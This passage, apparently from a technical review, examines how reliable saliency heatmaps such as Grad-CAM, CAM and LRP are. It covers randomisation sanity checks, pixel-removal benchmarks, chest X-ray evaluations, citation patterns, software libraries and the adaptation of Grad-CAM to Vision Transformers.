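Relevance-CAM multiplies the feature maps by relevance, so it loses LRP's distinguishing property of dividing the score. It also keeps Grad-CAM's averaging problem. In the earlier example with activations of 2 and 4, where the network used only the first position, LRP assigns relevances of 2 and 0. Relevance-CAM adds these into one weight for the channel and multiplies both activations by it, so the unused second position appears twice as strong as the first.

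## Do these heatmaps show what a convolutional network used?

An edge detector marks where the brightness changes sharply in a photograph. It involves no classifier and no training, but its output can look much like a published heatmap, with an animal's outline standing out from the background. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge detector output with heatmaps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They concluded from the resemblance that looking at a heatmap can't tell us whether it depends on the network at all.

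### Destroying what the network learned

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down until the whole network was random. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and measured how closely it matched the original. In the second, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

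Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Grad-CAM passes because randomizing the last layers makes its channel weights arbitrary, which changes the map. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the channel weights come straight from the last layer, so Grad-CAM is almost certain to pass. Guided backpropagation fails because it partly reconstructs the input image. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

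Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show why gradient maps outline edges even with an untrained filter. The network slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. Across a plain patch of sky, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

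With gradient times input, the shape of the bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomised, but the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The shape stayed visible because the gradient is multiplied by the input, so a black pixel with the value zero stays at zero whatever the gradient is. The basic LRP rule gives the same map in a ReLU network without biases, so a recognisable bird in such a map is no evidence that the network recognised one.

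Two details weaken the original result a little. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was random, which is the more damaging finding. Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. By structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

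In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) randomized the last layer of a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays. The rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after averaged only 0.03, which shows that the map depends on the trained weights. But such a map can still highlight the wrong part of the image, as Grad-CAM's did for the network that couldn't use the bottom of the image.

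### How positive-only relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues ran the LRP rules that Adebayo and colleagues hadn't, and found that the positive-only rule gives nearly the same map for every class. They computed VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a photograph of both animals. After they scaled both maps to a range of 0 to 1, the absolute differences between the maps added up to only 0.000371.

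This happens because the rule is repeated over many layers. Passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix $Z$, whose column $j$ lists the shares that neuron $j$ sends to its inputs. Under the positive-only rule no share is negative, so each step is a kind of averaging, and repeated averaging removes differences.

A made-up network has two neurons per layer. In the positive-only case, each neuron sends 0.75 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 0.25 to the other neuron in that lower layer. In the second case, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B starts with all of it on the second.

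| Layers passed | Class A, positive-only | Class B, positive-only | Class A, negative shares allowed | Class B, negative shares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 2.5 and −1.5 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.516 and 0.484 | 0.484 and 0.516 | 16.5 and −15.5 | −15.5 and 16.5 |

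After five layers the positive-only rule gives almost the same answer for both classes. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$:

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

For any relevance $v$ at the top, the result at the bottom is a multiple of $c$. If the rule conserves relevance exactly, the multiplier is the class score. The heatmap for every class is then the same picture multiplied by that class's score, and rescaling for display removes the multiplier. Conservation holds in every row of the table, so checking it does not reveal the problem.

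Negative shares prevent the convergence, but in the last two columns they push the classes further apart at every layer, and the numbers grow far beyond the starting relevance of 1. The modified rules were meant to suppress this noise.

To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set back. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Almost all the modified rules reached at least 0.99, including the common setting with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999 even in a network with six layers.

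Two methods did not converge. One was the basic rule, which is only gradient times input. The other was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. A setting of $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps. CAM and Grad-CAM don't have this problem, because they stop at a convolutional layer and use ordinary weights or gradients.

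The usual combination of rules only partly avoids this convergence. When LRP applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers, changing the class can still brighten or darken whole regions, but the fine detail within a region stays the same. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the convergence remained. An LRP heatmap may therefore show that the dog's region counted towards "spaniel", but the fur and eyes visible in the heatmap would look the same for any class.

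Sixt and colleagues suggest that this went unnoticed because most test images contain one object. If a photograph shows only a horse, a map that marks the most prominent object looks correct for "horse".

### A reply from the inventors of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomization is a poor way to rank methods. Five of the paper's six authors helped invent LRP. They start by noting that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly under randomization but clearly beat gradient saliency and gradient times input on another test. That test covers the 30 highest-ranked squares with a blurred copy of the image and measures the drop in the output.

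This is partly due to how the randomization test measures similarity. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average if one of them is random noise. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which improves gradient saliency's score for a reason unrelated to how well it explains the network.

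Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing a network's top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Large activations in the intact layers are also likely to contribute most to the output, even when the weights that follow are random. In networks with residual connections, the signal can bypass a randomized layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34 and found that its 1000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

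They agree that a heatmap should react when the weights change. They propose using randomization as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it means that gradient saliency's excellent scores are little evidence that it is better than other methods that pass.

The reply is a much weaker defense of the positive-only rule. The cat and dog maps came from a fully trained network, and the cosine test did not change the weights, so neither depends on randomizing a network or on a similarity score that favors noisy maps. Good results in tests that cover squares of the image don't refute the finding either, because covering the object in a single-object picture lowers the output, and a map that highlights prominent objects for any class will do well.

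Later work is consistent with this interpretation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) identifies a step shared by guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and positive-only LRP that filters out negative signals. It uses this step to explain why their maps do well in occlusion tests and why they are insensitive to weight randomization. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to weight randomization.

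The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and gradient saliency both passed on these tasks, and both marked the object that determined the label. So one failure on ImageNet doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the network on every task, though it is a good reason to test the method before relying on it.

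### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

In a deletion test, the network may fail simply because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall when altered images look unfamiliar to a network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network's drop in accuracy came mainly from their unfamiliar look.

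Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should be much less accurate. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with those from a random ordering of the pixels.

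A small artificial problem shows why retraining can matter. Only four of the 16 features in the data carried information, and the features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

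On photographs, gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ordering, and usually did worse. The same methods had seemed to work without retraining. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or LRP, but their result casts some doubt on LRP's lead in the region-perturbation test, which involved no retraining.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR with Grad-CAM on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, whereas with guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps, and the paper's own method caught up when its maps were blurred. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent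 bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can compensate for scattered missing pixels. Removing pixels according to a smooth map instead deletes a whole region at once. If so, part of Grad-CAM's good score comes from its coarse grid and would remain even if the grid values were somewhat wrong.

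Retraining has other costs besides computing time:

- The retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. It may learn to use pixels that the original network ignored.
- If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are gone, even if the original network used only one of them.
- The holes can become clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels, and a hole in the shape of a bird may well identify the bird.

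The deletion test examines the original network, but on altered images unlike those it was trained on. ROAR retrains on the altered images, so it examines a different network. Binder and colleagues covered regions with a blurred copy of the image, a compromise that keeps the colours but removes the texture. A deletion test with mild changes seems more relevant than ROAR for finding out what a particular network used, provided that it also deletes regions in random order for comparison and gives similar results when the deleted regions are filled in different ways.

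There is no standard procedure for evaluating these heatmaps. In their 2026 review of 57 papers on CAM methods, Eshghi and colleagues found that researchers often measure faithfulness, localization and robustness under different protocols, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

### Changing the map and keeping the predictions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, asked whether someone could alter a network so that it makes nearly the same predictions but produces misleading heatmaps. They took trained networks and trained them further on a sum of two terms,

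$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}},$$

where the first term penalizes wrong classifications and the second penalizes any heatmap that differs from the one the manipulator wants. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

In one version, the target heatmap highlighted the border of the image, whatever the image showed. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 ImageNet images on which this succeeded by Heo and colleagues' criterion, and the accuracy of the network's first guess before and after.

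| Network | Original accuracy | Grad-CAM maps changed | Accuracy afterwards | LRP maps changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 97.3 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 26.6 | 72.5 |

They applied the LRP penalty to relevance at a late convolutional layer, and the pixel-level maps also changed. In another version, they tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked on VGG19 and partly on ResNet50, but almost never on DenseNet121.

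The new maps would be correct if the altered networks had started to use the frame or the firetruck. Heo and colleagues report a check for this kind of change for only one of the manipulations, in which they trained a DenseNet121 to give low Grad-CAM values to the regions that used to have the highest. When they removed regions in the order of the old map, the altered network's output fell about as fast as the original network's. When they followed the new map, the output fell more slowly than with a random ordering. So the network still relied on much the same regions, and the new map was wrong. The check has the usual weakness of deletion tests, but the result is hard to explain otherwise.

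This is possible because many networks can classify the same images equally well while having different gradients, and all the attacked methods depend on gradients in some form. Grad-CAM was easy to manipulate even though it had passed the randomization tests.

The practical danger is that someone could use this kind of manipulation to hide a fault. Heo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict income, and LRP showed that it gave high importance to race and sex. After they manipulated the network, its accuracy was essentially the same, but the two features no longer stood out. A regulator who received only the altered network and its heatmaps would have seen no sign of the bias. A heatmap therefore can't prove that a network behaves well when its developer has a reason to cheat. The experiment doesn't show that heatmaps of honestly trained networks are wrong, since ordinary training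 includes no penalty on the map.

### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Chest X-rays are a demanding test of localization because radiologists can mark where a disease is visible, and their accuracy sets a standard. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from several methods, including Grad-CAM, with that standard. According to Chapagai and colleagues' summary, the heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did.

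Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on their own DenseNet-121 using the same benchmark, which has 520 findings that one group of radiologists outlined and another group located independently. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings, compared with 88.8% for the points the second group marked.

The results vary widely around this average. The map located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but it located thickening of the lining of the lungs 5.3% of the time on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi.

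A miss like this does not always mean that the heatmap is wrong. The network may have missed the disease, so there was no evidence to show. In the Stanford X-rays, which include the benchmark, the hit rate was 54.1% over all marked findings but 68.7% over those that the network had reported. The network may also have reported the disease for a bad reason, such as a mark that is common on one hospital's X-rays, in which case a correct heatmap should highlight that mark instead of the disease.

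The map itself can also be inaccurate. Its grid has only 10 by 10 cells for an image 320 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a small nodule. Averaging the gradients is not a problem here, because DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling.

A hit rate can't separate these causes. An experimenter has to change the image, such as by covering the highlighted area and then the diseased area, and see which change affects the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this kind of test to confirm that their horse classifier used the copyright tag. Without such a test, the 57.5% hit rate measures the network and the heatmap together.

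A heatmap that matches where people look is equally hard to interpret. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared Grad-CAM maps with recordings of where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. By one measure, the maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. The network may have used the same evidence as the radiologists, or both may have responded to the prominent parts of the image.

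### Can people use them to catch mistakes?

Hospitals have a more practical reason to show a heatmap beside a prediction, since they hope a reader will notice when the network has used the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a simple, automated version of this idea on 303,768 decisions from three sites. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest rather than the shoulders, margins or background. They then tested whether this concentration distinguished correct reports of disease from false alarms, and compared it with the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was above the threshold for reporting the disease.

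In the first two columns of numbers below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the result of adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based detector fitted at the training hospital.

| X-rays | Heatmap on the chest | Network's confidence | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital (NIH) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
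| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The heatmap was a useful guide only in Hanoi, and even there confidence was better. Adding the heatmap still made the detector worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital but went with fewer in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think a different mix of diseases caused much of this reversal.

False alarms made up about 64% of the DenseNet's reports at the training hospital, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the reports lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

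The failure makes sense given how the map is computed. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct report. The map can therefore accurately show what the network used without indicating that the network is wrong.

This is strong evidence against one automatic check. A radiologist might notice details that a measure of the whole chest ignores, such as a bright spot on the wrong lung. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists read the maps, but they cite a randomized study in which showing clinicians explanations failed to offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. In Selvaraju and colleagues' crowd studies, heatmaps helped people identify the class being explained, which is easier than noticing that a prediction is wrong.

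Heatmaps helped most clearly with the copyright tag and the classifier that confused doctors with nurses. In both cases, the heatmaps raised a suspicion that researchers who knew the network well could test by editing photographs or changing the training data. A clinician who sees one heatmap beside one prediction usually can't run either test.

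## How often are the three methods cited, and why?

People still use these heatmaps despite doubts about them. By mid-2026, the Grad-CAM paper had more than 12,000 citations even on a strict count, nearly twice as many as the CAM paper. These counts come from Rankless, a website that takes its data from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. The Grad-CAM figures below are from Rankless' *Devi Parikh*, the profile of one of Grad-CAM's authors, and the CAM figure is from Rankless' *Bolei Zhou*. For LRP, Rankless' *Wojciech Samek* gives only an upper limit, the total citations for all 139 papers by one of LRP's six authors.

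| Work | Citations | Index and date |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, 2016 conference version | 6,518 | Rankless, June 2026 |
| Grad-CAM, 2017 conference version | 12,321 | Rankless, May 2026 |
| Grad-CAM, short paper of 2016 | 44 | Rankless, May 2026 |
| All 139 papers by an author of LRP | about 12,700 | Rankless, 2025 |

The last figure, the total for Samek's 139 papers, is only slightly higher than Grad-CAM's count. The LRP paper could match Grad-CAM only if the other 138 had almost no citations. But those include the work on deep Taylor decomposition, the region-perturbation test and the horse classifier, and Rankless places only 34 of the 139 under explainable AI. The LRP paper's count must therefore be well below Grad-CAM's.

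### Why the counts differ

Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which leaves out many recent papers. Under this rule, the count for Parikh's work falls from 56,500 to 26,300. Another site, which apparently repeats OpenAlex's number, gave Selvaraju and colleagues' paper 20,561 citations in April 2026. That site doesn't explain what it counts, so the figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

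The Grad-CAM paper also exists in several versions. Selvaraju and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2016 and revised it three times, most recently in December 2019. They published a short paper in November 2016, a conference paper in 2017 and a journal article in 2020. An index may combine the citations of these versions or split them over several entries. Rankless, for example, lists the short paper and the conference paper separately.

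Citation counts also depend on which documents a database covers. Crossref, an organisation with which publishers register their articles, counts references from other registered works, according to its *More metadata for machines*. A reference in an unregistered thesis or manuscript is therefore not counted. Google Scholar includes many such documents and usually gives higher numbers, so it makes little sense to compare one paper's Google Scholar count with another's Crossref count.

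### Grad-CAM beside LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Three other explanation methods are about as well known. LIME varies an input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

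*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) compares all of these in a single index. Jacovi collected 5199 papers on explainability from Semantic Scholar in December 2022. He then ranked the computer science papers cited most by the computer scientists who wrote those 5199 papers. The table gives each ranked paper's share of those citations.

| Method | Share of citations |
|---|---|
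| LIME | 1.4% |
| SHAP | 1.0% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6% |
| LRP | 0.5% |

CAM did not make the top ten. LRP came close to Grad-CAM, and because the figures are rounded to a tenth of a percent, the true gap could be almost zero. So computer scientists who study explanations gave LRP nearly as much attention as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's much higher total probably comes mostly from people who want to explain an image classifier but have no particular interest in explanation methods.

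Jacovi warns that his collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's keywords. The index also contains mistakes, such as listing *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues' paper on LRP's rules, among the most cited psychology papers.

### Grad-CAM in medical imaging

The use of these methods is best documented in medicine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies and counted 76 uses of an explanation method, including 36 of Grad-CAM, 9 of attention maps and 6 of SHAP. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies that classify photographs of the mouth. Of the 47 that explained their model, 31 used Grad-CAM, five used attention maps, three used SHAP and one used LIME; the review does not list LRP.

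The pattern was similar during the pandemic. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan* reviewed the 100 most cited papers on its subject and found explanation methods in 25 of them. CAM and its variants were the most popular, and LIME and LRP were less common.

LIME and SHAP lead in Jacovi's table, but Grad-CAM is far ahead of both in these reviews. The type of data is a likely reason. According to *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, researchers mostly use SHAP and LIME for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of test results, while Grad-CAM has become the de facto standard for medical images.

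Demand for explanations in medical AI is weaker than the talk about trust suggests. About 63% of the oral cancer studies and 75% of the COVID-19 papers used no explanation method. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used one, and the review couldn't specify which method at least eight of those used. Grad-CAM was among the most common methods, but most brain tumour studies did not add to its citation count.

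Medicine has produced a great many explainability papers, and Jacovi found that this research grew exponentially, with especially large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021. These papers cite computer science far more than they are cited by it, as one would expect of a field that borrows its methods. Because the reviews cover no other field, they don't show what share of Grad-CAM's citations comes from medicine.

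### The usual reasons for choosing it

People who use Grad-CAM often point out that it doesn't require them to change their network. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* attributes Grad-CAM's wide use to this, and *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* makes the same point by contrasting Grad-CAM with CAM.

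Grad-CAM doesn't require retraining, which helps explain why it overtook CAM. This explains less than it seems to, because CAM doesn't require retraining on ResNet or DenseNet either. The practical benefit of Grad-CAM is that the same code also works on VGG-16, and users don't have to check the network's final layers. Gradient saliency and LRP don't require retraining either, so this can't explain Grad-CAM's lead over them.

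Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, so speed is a good reason to prefer it to Score-CAM or the occlusion test, but not to gradient saliency or LRP, which also need only one.

A more distinctive advantage of Grad-CAM is that its heatmap differs from class to class. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* gives this, along with ease of use, as a reason to choose Grad-CAM over LIME and occlusion. But LIME and occlusion can also explain a chosen class, so Grad-CAM's advantage over them is smaller than the paper suggests. The difference is clearer with guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which give nearly the same heatmap for every class. Class-specific heatmaps are also less useful for the many medical classifiers that make a single yes-or-no decision about one organ, because there is no second object to distinguish.

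I suspect that appearance matters at least as much.

Grad-CAM's maps looked better to crowd workers than HiResCAM's more faithful ones. A single soft blob over a tumour is easier to read in a small figure than a pixel-level map full of red and blue specks.

Early software is a weaker explanation, because Grad-CAM and LRP had public code at about the same time. In November 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues announced that they had released code for Grad-CAM and an online demo, which let people try the method without programming. The publication list of HHI, the Berlin research institute where some of LRP's inventors work, includes a 2016 paper on an LRP toolbox.

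Grad-CAM is also cited because it is already popular. The white blood cell paper supports its choice partly by listing earlier blood-cell studies that used Grad-CAM, and the pneumonia paper applies the method after calling it the standard. An author who picks the usual method has less to justify to reviewers. This popularity would keep Grad-CAM ahead even if its original advantages had disappeared.

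### The software

Five packages cover most of what a researcher needs to produce these heatmaps:

- **pytorch-grad-cam** offers Grad-CAM and many of its variants for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework. The user supplies a trained network, a layer and a class. It also works on Vision Transformers, and Wall and colleagues cite it as a common implementation there.
- **Captum** is a general explanation library for PyTorch, developed at Meta. It includes Grad-CAM, LRP and Integrated Gradients.
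- **iNNvestigate** does a similar job for Keras, another framework, and comes with the ready-made combinations of LRP rules described earlier.
- **Zennit** applies LRP in PyTorch and lets the user assign different rules to different layers. Zennit's *Bibliography* lists the 2021 paper that presented it together with CoRelAy and ViRelAy, two companion programs for analysing the heatmaps of a whole dataset.
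- **LXT** extends LRP to the attention layers of Vision Transformers and large language models. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* describes a fast version and a slower one that follows the mathematics step by step. Both the pixels or words and the neurons inside the network receive relevance values.

Since Captum includes both methods, a lack of software can't be the main reason that fewer people use LRP today.

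### Why LRP has fewer citations

The extra work of supplying a rule for every layer type is a more convincing reason. Even LXT, which does much of that work for the user, needs a list of supported models and a guide to adding others.

Choosing the rules for LRP is a burden even when the software works. A hospital team that wants one figure for a paper can name Grad-CAM and the layer in a single sentence, but with LRP it would have to justify a combination of rules to reviewers.

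LRP's citations are also spread over more papers. A researcher who uses it might cite the 2015 article, the paper on deep Taylor decomposition or a later overview, all of which appear in Zennit's bibliography. Adding these up still wouldn't close the gap with Grad-CAM, because Samek co-wrote all three, and all his papers together have only about as many citations on Rankless as the Grad-CAM conference paper.

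Patents may discourage some companies from using LRP. According to LXT's documentation, LRP is patented and free to use only for personal and scientific purposes. This probably has little effect on citations, since most come from academic research, where use is free.

### What a citation shows

In applied work, a citation often means that the citing author ran the method, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the result. The oral cancer studies typically used Grad-CAM to illustrate which parts of an image the model used. The white blood cell paper goes further and presents its heatmaps as a way to verify that the network uses the nucleus and granules of a cell instead of the background, which can't be verified just by looking at a heatmap.

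Papers that criticize Grad-CAM also add to its citation count, because an index counts their citations the same way as those from papers that print a heatmap without comment. Draelos and Carin cite Grad-CAM in order to recommend a different method. The rhinosinusitis paper praises the method's flexibility but warns that Grad-CAM heatmaps don't always mark the diagnostically relevant region and can vary widely between networks trained for the same task. It calls for systematic measurement in place of visual inspection.

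A high citation count also doesn't measure the importance of a discovery. When Crossref began to publish its counts, it noted that Watson and Crick's 1953 article on the structure of DNA had 4,832 citations and that thousands of other works had more. A method that people can apply routinely, such as Grad-CAM, collects citations every time someone uses it. Routine use can also make authors careless about describing what they did. Wall and colleagues found that most of the 175 papers applying Grad-CAM or a related method to Vision Transformers don't fully explain how they adapted it.

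## What does "Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer" compute?

CAM carries over unchanged to Vision Transformers that average their patch tokens and pass the average through a single linear layer. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, derives the map for these models and for convolutional networks at once. Let $h_i$ be the final vector of patch $i$, with $N$ patches in all, and let $w_c$ and $b_c$ be the linear layer's weights and constant for class $c$. Then

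$$S_c = w_c^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(w_c^\top h_i + b_c\big).$$

Each term in the last sum is the score the linear layer would give to one patch token by itself, and the class score is the mean of these scores. The terms $w_c^\top h_i$, arranged on the patch grid, form the class activation map. The gradient at every patch token is $w_c/N$, so Grad-CAM produces the same map apart from its scale and the ReLU.

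Layer normalization can break this agreement if the model applies it after averaging the tokens. The score then also depends on the spread of the averaged token's values, which every patch affects. If the model normalizes each token before averaging, the derivation still holds for the normalized tokens.

Two made-up patch tokens, (3, 3, −3, −3) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), average to (1, 1, −1, −1). This average already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalization doesn't change it. A class that uses only the first entry gets a score of 1.

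| Way of scoring the tokens | First patch | Second patch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both tokens by the spread of the average | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Normalize each token by its own spread | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, before the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CAM still works if we subtract each token's own mean and divide every token by the spread of the averaged token. Normalizing each token separately gives scores that don't average to the class score. Grad-CAM does worse. Normalization removes the overall size of the averaged token, so doubling that token would leave the score at 1. As a result, the values in the Grad-CAM map always add up to zero before the ReLU, whatever the class score is. In this example every patch's value is zero, which would rarely happen in a real model.

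### A full computation for ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 computes its class scores from the [CLS] token, so CAM's derivation doesn't apply. To use Grad-CAM, someone has to choose which numbers inside the network will take the place of the convolutional feature maps. One common choice is the tokens as they leave the first layer normalization of a layer, just before attention. According to Wall and colleagues, the pytorch-grad-cam library and many studies use it. For layer 12 the computation takes five steps:

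1. Run the image through the network and keep the normalized tokens $Z$, a table with 768 columns and 197 rows, of which the first is [CLS] and the other 196 are the patches.
2. Backpropagate from the class score to $Z$ and average the gradient in each column over the patch rows. The average is the column's weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
3. In each patch row, multiply the entries by the column weights, add up the products, and set negative results to zero.
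4. Arrange the 196 results in 14 rows of 14, from left to right and top to bottom.
5. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, subtract the smallest value and divide by the range.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=2}^{197}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial Z_{ik}}, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k^c Z_{ik}\Big), \quad i = 2,\dots,197.$$

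The columns play the part of the channels and the patches play the part of the grid positions. Otherwise this is the original formula.

Some implementations take the gradient at [CLS] instead of averaging it over the patches, so that $\alpha_k^c = \partial S_c/\partial Z_{1k}$. The two weightings can produce opposite pictures. Here is a made-up case with four patches and two columns:

| Token | Activations | Gradients | Map with patch average | Map with [CLS] gradient |
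|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1 | removed | removed |
| Top left | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2, 2 | 0, −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1, 0 | 0, −2 | 1 | 0 |

The patch average gives column weights of 1 and −1, and the [CLS] gradient gives −0.5 and 1. The map made with the patch-average weights is brightest at the top left, where the map made with the [CLS] weights is dark.

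Grad-CAM's averaging problem takes a new form in a transformer. In the last layer, [CLS] receives a sum of the patches' value vectors weighted by attention, so the gradient that reaches a patch through its value vector is proportional to that patch's weight. Averaging the gradients over the patches replaces all these weights with their mean, and a patch with little or no attention weight can then appear bright. In the table, Grad-CAM gives the bottom-right patch a value of 1, although multiplying its activations by its own gradients gives 0.

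### Six places, twelve layers

Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer layer from which people could take the features. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16.

| Place | Size | What each row holds |
|---|---|---|
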